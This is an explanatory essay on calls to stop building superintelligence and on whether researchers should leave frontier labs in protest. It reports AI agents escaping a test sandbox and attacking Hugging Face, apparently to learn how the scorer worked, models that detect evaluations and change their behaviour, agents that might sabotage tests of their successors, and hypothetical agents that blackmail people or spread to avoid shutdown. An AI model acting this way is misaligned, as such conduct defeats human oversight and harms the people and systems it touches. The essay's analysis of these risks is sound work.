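# Calls to stop building general superintelligence, and whether AI researchers should leave frontier labs in protest

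## What superintelligence is, who is building it, and what is being asked of them

General superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one, but several of the largest AI companies have said they intend to. Many researchers and campaigners, along with some of those companies' employees, argue that nobody should build it until people know how to control it. Some of them also argue that anyone who agrees should stop working for the companies.

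### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

The word "general" matters because computers have beaten people at single tasks for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman because its predictions are more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. But AlphaFold can't draft an email or decide which protein is worth studying. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes it from superintelligence for this reason, and reserves the term for systems with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". The calls to stop are not aimed at tools like AlphaFold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, lists AlphaFold among narrow systems and recommends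 building competent but narrow AI instead.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work, and most people expect it to come before superintelligence. Definitions vary a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* sets the threshold at roughly the ability of the median human, while OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can therefore disagree about whether the same system qualifies. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

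Today's models are very uneven, so a model can be superhuman at some tasks and still fall short of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In the same issue, he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

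No superintelligence exists, but one way to picture it is as a single system that is as good at the work of every profession as AlphaFold is at predicting protein shapes, and that can also choose its own problems and carry out long plans. *Keep the Future Human* compares dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Whether such a system is possible is a separate question from whether anyone should build it. On the first question, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports no principled argument that AI progress would stop at the level of the most capable humans.

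### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The three best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their newest large models were close in capability in mid-November 2026, when Zvi put them within four points of one another on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The labs all build their models in roughly the same way.

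The work starts with pretraining. A model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with random values. Engineers run enormous amounts of text through it, and at each point the network predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of these corrections, on tens of thousands of chips, the network can continue almost any text and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably.

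In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing software or answering questions, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs use this stage to turn a text predictor into an agent, meaning a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Much of the worry about it arises at this stage, because the behaviour that scores highly may not be what the developers wanted.

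Staff and outside evaluators then test the model. They measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as hacking, and look for behaviour its developers did not intend. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The results are also getting harder to trust. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Evaluators using standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

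Release is the last step, and labs usually use a new model internally before they sell access to it, sometimes for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that staff were already using for research. A rule that only covered public releases would therefore miss much of what the calls to stop are about.

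### Who does what

Capabilities researchers make models more capable. They design and run pretraining, build the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and write the software that keeps the chips in use. If superintelligence is built with current methods, their work will contribute to it most directly.

Safety researchers try to make models behave as intended, or to find out when they do not. Some study alignment, some study the network's internals, and others write tests or build systems that monitor agents at work. Monitoring is now mostly automatic. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them.

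Policy staff write the company's internal safety rules, advise its leaders and deal with governments, which can mean arguing for or against regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders publicly warned of danger.

Work often crosses these divisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to score a model's output, grew partly out of safety research and later helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. An engineer who maintains the training software may support a safety experiment and the next big capabilities run on the same day. A job title is therefore only a rough guide to what somebody contributes, which makes it harder to say who, if anyone, ought to leave.

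AI agents now do much of this work. Anthropic grades its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, agents were doing at least large chunks of the work under close human direction in more than 90% of it. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November. The companies report these numbers themselves, and each chooses its own measure. People still set research directions and approve hard-to-reverse decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the companies a reason to hand over more. If AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and the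 cycle repeats, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

### Where things stood in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check on how much all this speeds up research. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.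 In informal polls, employees guessed that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic itself told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress, though Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that it based this on the models it expects to build, not on those it has.

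Forecasts of what follows differ widely. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. OpenAI is aiming for a lesser milestone, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. At the slow end, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. That survey is old, and some recent forecasts have proved too cautious. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But superintelligence within a year would require more acceleration than METR found. A single doubling of speed would cut twenty years of work at the old pace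 to ten, and cutting it to one would require the pace to keep rising. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Its measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate progress on the rest. Nobody outside the labs, and possibly nobody inside them, has the evidence to settle which forecast is right.

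### Stopping and leaving

The critics of the labs make two claims that are easily confused. The first is about what anyone should build. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. A system is controllable if people can direct it, correct it and shut it down even when it is more capable than they are. A prohibition is a binding ban, usually until stated conditions are met. It goes further than pacing, which slows the improvement of capabilities without fully halting it. A pause halts the training of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

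The other claim is that people should leave companies that are trying to build superintelligence if they think nobody should build it yet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to a race towards systems he thought might be impossible to control.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not announce his own departure. The remarks Axios quoted don't call for a prohibition, but an alignment researcher with similar views could sign the Future of Life Institute's statement, campaign for a law to enact it, and still keep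 her job at a lab. Her reason could be that, until a law binds every lab, she would rather hers employed people who might catch a dangerous model.

She may be wrong, but she isn't contradicting herself. Her signature expresses a view about what all the labs should do under a common rule, which doesn't settle what one person should do without one. Concluding that she should resign takes a further premise. One possible premise is that her work brings superintelligence closer and the company could not easily replace her. Another is that contributing is wrong even if someone else would do the work, because it makes her share moral responsibility for what the company does, which philosophers call complicity. Conversely, a researcher could quit because she finds her employer reckless and still think that a worldwide ban would never work.

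In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman introduced two of the standard terms for these choices. Exit means leaving an organisation one objects to, and voice means trying to change it by speaking up. A protest resignation uses both, since the employee leaves over the employer's conduct and says so publicly. Conscientious refusal means keeping the job while openly declining tasks one believes to be wrong, as when an engineer agrees to build monitoring tools but won't work on the next pretraining run.

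## The argument that superintelligence should not be built until it can be controlled

The case for stopping comes in many versions, but most of them rest on five premises:

1. Somebody may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would reliably control it.
3. Losing control of it could be catastrophic and irreversible.
4. The first failure may therefore leave no chance to correct it.
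5. People who impose such a risk on others must show beforehand that it is acceptable.

Nobody has shown that yet, so nobody should build superintelligence until somebody does.

The hedges in the list matter, because the argument needs only a serious risk of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the much stronger claim stated in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who finds them far too confident could still accept all five premises, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is reason enough to ask for proof of safety first.

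### How soon it might arrive

AI agents already do much of the work of improving AI, and senior people at the labs expect them to do more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed until it became recursive self-improvement. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect agents to develop their own successors without human direction or review between 2027 and 2028.

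Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, explained in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) how automating AI research could lead to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which then find further improvements. Diminishing returns and the limited supply of chips slow this loop. If the loop is strong enough to overcome them, Christiano thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He thinks full automation is several months to several years away, and calls the evidence on the loop's strength very uncertain.

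Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that the loop is that strong. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, with bigger gains in each generation and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to keep these conditions from being met. Adding agents and chips also adds repetition and waste, so he thinks the trend will look in retrospect more like a straight line than an exponential.

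The pace of self-improvement depends a lot on how much friction there is. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under two years. If each later round takes 95% as long, ten rounds take about eight years. Nobody has measured the real ratio. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback in which models help build better models, while others, including Lambert, apply it only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. METR instead asks whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

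Lambert's objection is strong against predictions of a sudden leap, but weaker against the claim that somebody may build superintelligence soon. Steady progress could get there too, and Lambert himself expects momentous and destabilising changes in the next few years. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lambert wrote in *One resignation turned the embers* that many lab employees are out of touch in ways that affect their forecasts, and that people at the labs work with "a religious energy". That is a fair reason to discount any date a lab employee gives. But Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere, and says it would be harmful to dismiss the whole discussion on the grounds that the disasters haven't happened yet.

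### Whether language models can get there at all

Other sceptics think the labs are working on the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that a model trained to predict text learns how people describe the world rather than how it behaves. He thinks such a model cannot predict the consequences of actions well enough to plan as people do, and that more text won't fix this. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

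In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine, that such machines may be impossible, and that if they are possible, they are many key innovations away. He describes today's agents as ordinary programs that send a language model a description of the goal and the current state, prompt it for the next action, carry out that action and repeat. Newport doesn't believe this loop can become superintelligent, because the model's abilities are too limited and uneven.

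It's hard to know how much weight to give this. Predictions that language models will never do some specific thing have fared badly over the past year. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios. But mathematics is a favourable case because a grader can check a proof, and Pachocki concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A model could keep improving at mathematics and still lack the general understanding LeCun is talking about.

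Uneven abilities may also offer less protection than they seem to. Pachocki points out that an AI system doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous. It only has to surpass enough of them. A system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research but hopeless at writing novels would fall short of superintelligence, and people might still be unable to control it. Nor would the problem go away if LeCun turned out to be right about language models, because somebody could build superintelligence with the methods he prefers. (He has suggested that such systems would be easier to constrain. Nobody has built one capable enough to test the idea.)

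In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport also calls on the companies to stop amplifying one kind of system, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks on what they do. He thinks this would cost them almost no revenue, though he may be underestimating how much the labs' own research now depends on long-running agents. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible.

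### Why nobody can promise control

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because training produces a network that nobody can fully explain as a whole. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain. He says large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, an analogy Soares also discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex rather than people who care about passing on their genes. Those desires once helped people pass on their genes, but people went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, training an AI system to behave well may give it drives that merely coincide with good behaviour during training. Christiano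 has a related worry about reinforcement learning, which labs use to make agents get as much reward as they can. An agent that learns to pursue reward, or something correlated with it, could have a motive to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI system tries to accomplish the task it has been set, from value alignment, where it holds to broad principles even when instructions conflict or in situations unlike anything in its training. Value alignment is harder, and he thinks both main methods for producing it have weaknesses. In one, a grader, usually another AI model, rewards behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on training having covered enough situations. The other uses training text to give the model a well-behaved character. That character may not survive further training on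 very hard objectives, because the model can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

Checking whether the training worked is getting harder too. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs of trouble. The company tries not to train this reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable because models now mix private reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to oversee models, said in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them, according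 to Fortune (2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger has said much the same.

Most models, however, behave well most of the time. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it. Perhaps control will come the way reliability came to aircraft, through a long series of fixes without a grand theory. But Pachocki says alignment also has to improve faster than general capability, and that it may not. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. That is reassuring about coding agents in ordinary use, but it has little bearing on the unusual situations that worry alignment researchers, and OpenAI ran into one of those in July.

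### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out and compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a channel to communicate. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors OpenAI's governance, notes that OpenAI itself called the events a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked.

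This is strong evidence that nobody can reliably control even current systems. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents and failed. Its training also carried over only partly to the new situation. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into systems that were plainly out of bounds. METR's finding about the scorer also fits Christiano's account of agents that pursue reward in ways nobody intended.

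It's much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI could still respond, including by pausing parts of its model development. Nothing in these accounts shows the agents seeking lasting power or trying to survive. The setup was also unusual. According to Newport, the agents behind last summer's attacks had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, minimal checks on their actions, and long stretches without supervision. Engineers could fix much of that with better containment, without solving alignment. But containment still depends on its designers thinking of every way out, and that should get harder as the agents become more capable than the designers.

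### "Not yet" and "never"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no method of controlling superintelligence exists. One of his arguments is a paradox about a perfectly obedient machine that is ordered to disobey. It disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses, so no machine can obey every order. He also argues that people cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent system will do, or fully verify a system that keeps learning and changing itself.

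The paradox proves very little. It rules out obedience to every conceivable order, which control doesn't require. An off switch, for example, doesn't have to handle paradoxical orders. Computer science has many similar results, such as the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers still routinely prove useful things about particular programs, usually by writing them so that a proof is possible. Yampolskiy would have to show that no superintelligence could be designed this way, and a general impossibility result doesn't show that.

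His stronger argument is that a superintelligence would have to stay under control for as long as it existed. A 1% chance of losing control each year would become about a 63% chance over a century. Control would therefore have to keep getting more reliable, not just reach a good level once.

The right policy depends on whether control is unsolved or impossible. If it is unsolved, it makes sense to forbid superintelligence until somebody solves it, fund the people working on it, and agree in advance what evidence would justify lifting the ban. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban of this kind. If control is impossible, no evidence could ever justify lifting the ban, and alignment research on superintelligence is wasted effort or, worse, a source of false confidence. Advocates of a permanent ban also have to justify giving up any benefits of superintelligence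 forever, which is hard to do with arguments that haven't persuaded most of the field.

Yudkowsky and Soares take a position between delaying superintelligence and never building it. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. But they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a delay so long that most people alive today would see no difference from a permanent ban. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help.

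### What losing control would mean

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three degrees of losing control: small deviations; "bounded" losses, in which people can still contain the damage, though perhaps with great effort or expense; and strict loss of control. They count this year's incidents as bounded. The argument for stopping is about strict loss of control, so its proponents have to explain why people couldn't just turn the system off.

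In an essay described by Axios, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. They wouldn't depend on any single machine, so shutting one down wouldn't stop them. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people to cooperate by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. If its aims left no room for people, it could take the energy and land they need to live. Christiano expects that without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and says that most people could then die.

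Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Keeping humans alive might take almost none of its resources. But people who survived under a system they couldn't correct would have no way to regain the power to decide anything important, including whether to keep the system.

Estimates of the probability vary and measure different things. Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Shirin Ghaffary (2026) recalls in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk has put the chance of humanity's destruction as high as 20%. None of these numbers comes from a model anyone could check, and Christiano says his express subjective beliefs.

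Ghaffary also reports a common suspicion that such warnings are marketing, or an attempt to shape regulation in the industry's favour. A sales motive could explain why a chief executive talks up the power of his product, but it doesn't explain well why alignment staff would announce that they can't control what their employer is building. Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. Their sincerity doesn't make them right, but it does mean critics have to answer the argument itself.

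### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of superintelligence can't rely on learning from failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. While a system is too weak to escape human control, its developers can watch it go wrong and repair it. Once it is strong enough to escape, a serious failure may leave them no chance to try again. Developers therefore have to test their methods on systems that couldn't take over, and the methods then have to work on one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

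Critics reply that capabilities rise from one model to the next rather than in a single launch, and that weaker systems fail in smaller ways first, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Developers learn something from each failure before the stakes go up. This reply is strong if progress is as gradual as Lambert expects, but weaker if a lab passes through several generations of models in a few months, because people need time to work out what went wrong and persuade a company to change course.

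The lessons also have to carry over to stronger systems, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. A fix that stops a model misbehaving in tests may only teach it to recognise tests. Pachocki says that future systems must hold to human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching, which is hard to establish through observation. Pistillo and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call a misalignment cycle. If misaligned agents help to train the next generation, they could pass on their aims and sabotage the tests that would have exposed them. Developers would then be drawing lessons from evidence that the agents had tampered with. Pistillo and colleagues also argue that the cycle doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because agents that already do research inside a lab are in a position to start it.

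### Learning by building

Many researchers at the labs think the danger can only be studied by building more capable systems. Pachocki points out that the two most useful safety techniques of recent years, training on human preferences and reading chains of thought, were closely tied to general progress in AI. Labs couldn't monitor chains of thought until they had built models that reason in text. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how training generalises, at least without help from more powerful AI.

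Bostrom argues that before AGI exists, safety researchers have to guess at the design they will need to make safe. Once a lab has built the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it at scale, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

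Bostrom's argument assumes that there is a gap between having the system and launching it, and that the danger comes mainly at launch. But the Hugging Face attack took place during testing. Labs also use models internally before release, so a dangerous system could be doing research inside the company throughout the pause meant for studying it. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, though he thinks his conclusions should apply to more complicated cases.

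He may also be too hopeful about the tests. In one of his models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 20% of the time. Even tests that match the risk this closely can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be worse, since models often recognise when they're being tested. The windfall isn't guaranteed either. In Pachocki's experience, stronger models have made studying chains of thought, an important research method, less reliable.

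None of this refutes the case for learning by building, since researchers do learn from each new model and would learn less if all development stopped. But that supports building a slightly more capable model, not building a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Nobody knows at what level of capability between the two the experiment stops being worth the risk.

Pachocki regards defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Hackers, terrorists and rogue agents will have powerful AI, so everyone else will need it to defend against them. He says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument also assumes that the defensive systems will be aligned, which is in doubt. Some of the defensive work can start now with current models, and he thinks there is a narrow window for using the best of them to secure critical systems.

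### Who has to prove what

A company that wants to open a nuclear power station or sell a new drug has to show regulators that it is safe enough, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. People who live near a reactor never agreed to the danger and can't easily get away from it. Superintelligence would put everyone in that position, so the case for asking developers to show safety first looks stronger here than anywhere else. Pachocki accepts a version of this argument for capable AI in general. He wants safety bars that developers must meet before they continue, and "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe.

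The standard for safety can't be zero risk, since no technology meets it. But with more than 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone equals about 80 million expected deaths, and nobody would license a power station with that risk. Bostrom's objection to the whole argument starts from the roughly 170,000 people who already die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year without it would mean nearly as many deaths as that 1% risk. He says that not building it is therefore also a gamble. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Yampolskiy has used, and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

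The comparison leaves out consent. The patient chooses for himself, whereas a lab would be choosing for everyone, including healthy people. Bostrom can answer that a ban also imposes a choice on people who are dying and would take the chance. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether letting them die is as bad as killing others. The numbers can't settle that disagreement, but they can show what someone who considers the two equally bad should conclude.

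### The price of a year's delay

Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end nearly all deaths, and that only people alive today count. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds it now, d the amount by which a year's delay would lower that risk, and m the share of people who die in an ordinary year. Building now gives each person a 1 − r chance of surviving. Waiting a year means first living through the year, with probability 1 − m, and then facing a smaller risk of r − d. Waiting is better if

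(1 − m)(1 − r + d) > 1 − r,

which rearranges to

d > m(1 − r) / (1 − m).

If the risk is 10% and yearly mortality is 0.73%, close to the actual figure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if safety work can cut the risk by more than about 0.66 percentage points, to below 9.34%. In a group of 1,000 people, building now saves 900 on average. If they wait, about 7 people die during the year, so the remaining 993 need a survival chance of at least 90.66% for the delay to break even.

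That isn't a high bar for a field that has barely begun, and a year of work that removed a tenth of the risk would easily clear it. People would still disagree about the delay, because m differs between them. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so her threshold is about 0.06 percentage points. For somebody with a 5% chance of dying, it is 4.7 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old or ill should generally prefer an earlier launch, but not all of them will. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström gives his age as 58 and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

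Bostrom's own models are less favourable to waiting. He assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, to match an average remaining life of about 40 years. Using that rate in the formula above raises the threshold to 2.3 points. In his basic timing model, with an initial risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes about a fifth of the remaining risk every year. If it removes half, the best delay is about a year and a half. Longer delays make sense when the initial risk is high. If that risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the same equations give a best delay of about nine years.

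These results depend mostly on the prospect of very long life. In his simplest model, superintelligence is built either now or never. Success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so any risk of annihilation below 97% is worth taking. If success raised it only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. No one knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, or how soon its treatments would reach most people. Discounting the distant future also favours waiting in the basic model, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries.

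The other large assumption is that only existing people count. Suppose that all future people together matter F times as much as everybody alive now, and that a catastrophe would prevent them from existing. A year's delay would do them almost no harm, so the threshold falls to m(1 − r) / (1 − m + F). With the same 10% risk and 0.73% mortality, the threshold depends on F as follows.

| Weight of future people, relative to everyone alive | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
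| --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 percentage points |
| Equal | 0.33 |
| 9 times | 0.066 |
| 99 times | 0.0066 |

Someone who cares even moderately about future generations should therefore accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best from an impersonal point of view if they lowered the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he said he had set that perspective aside and that anyone looking for the best overall timeline would have to consider factors he hadn't covered.

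The threshold doesn't fall to zero, because other threats could also wipe out humanity during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.09 points, no matter how much weight the future was given. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared these two kinds of risk and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. The same model implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the people running the labs.

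All of these calculations assume a value for d, the number people know least about. A year's delay might lower the risk by several points if researchers use it to study current models closely, but it might not lower the risk at all if they do no extra safety work. Bostrom lists ways a pause could even raise the risk, such as pushing development into secret military programmes, or letting faster chips pile up so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes. If one company stops for a year while its rivals carry on, d could be close to zero.

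## What the calls demand, and whether one company can stop alone

A halt by only one company may not delay superintelligence by much, so a campaign's effect depends heavily on whom it asks to stop. Some proposals cover every developer in the world, while others would start with a single company. They also differ in who would enforce the halt and what would end it.

### The pause letter and the Statement

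The first call to reach a wide public was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, while developers and outside experts agreed on safety protocols. If the labs didn't pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

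No lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and announced it in July. The letter got many politicians and journalists talking about the risks, but so did GPT-4, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

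Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it came too early. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them for longer. That is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the time to hire experts and write rules, which they are now trying to do while the models improve much faster.

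In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a prohibition with no time limit. Lifting the ban would require both scientific consensus and strong public support, so the public could keep it in place even if experts were satisfied. The statement specifies neither an enforcer nor a way to measure consensus, which probably made it easier to sign. The signatories include Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading labs did not sign.

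At the same time, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A campaign paid for that poll, and the 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. But later figures show similar concern. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The exact numbers may depend on the wording of the questions, but only very odd wording would turn them into support for the current pace.

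### A treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, published a draft agreement for a worldwide halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

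These limits are very low. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing power as the draft would allow, so nobody could legally train another model like it from scratch, though people could keep using existing models. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would eventually let a small run produce what now takes a large one. This ban would affect university researchers as well as the big labs, and inspectors would find research much harder to check than a warehouse of chips.

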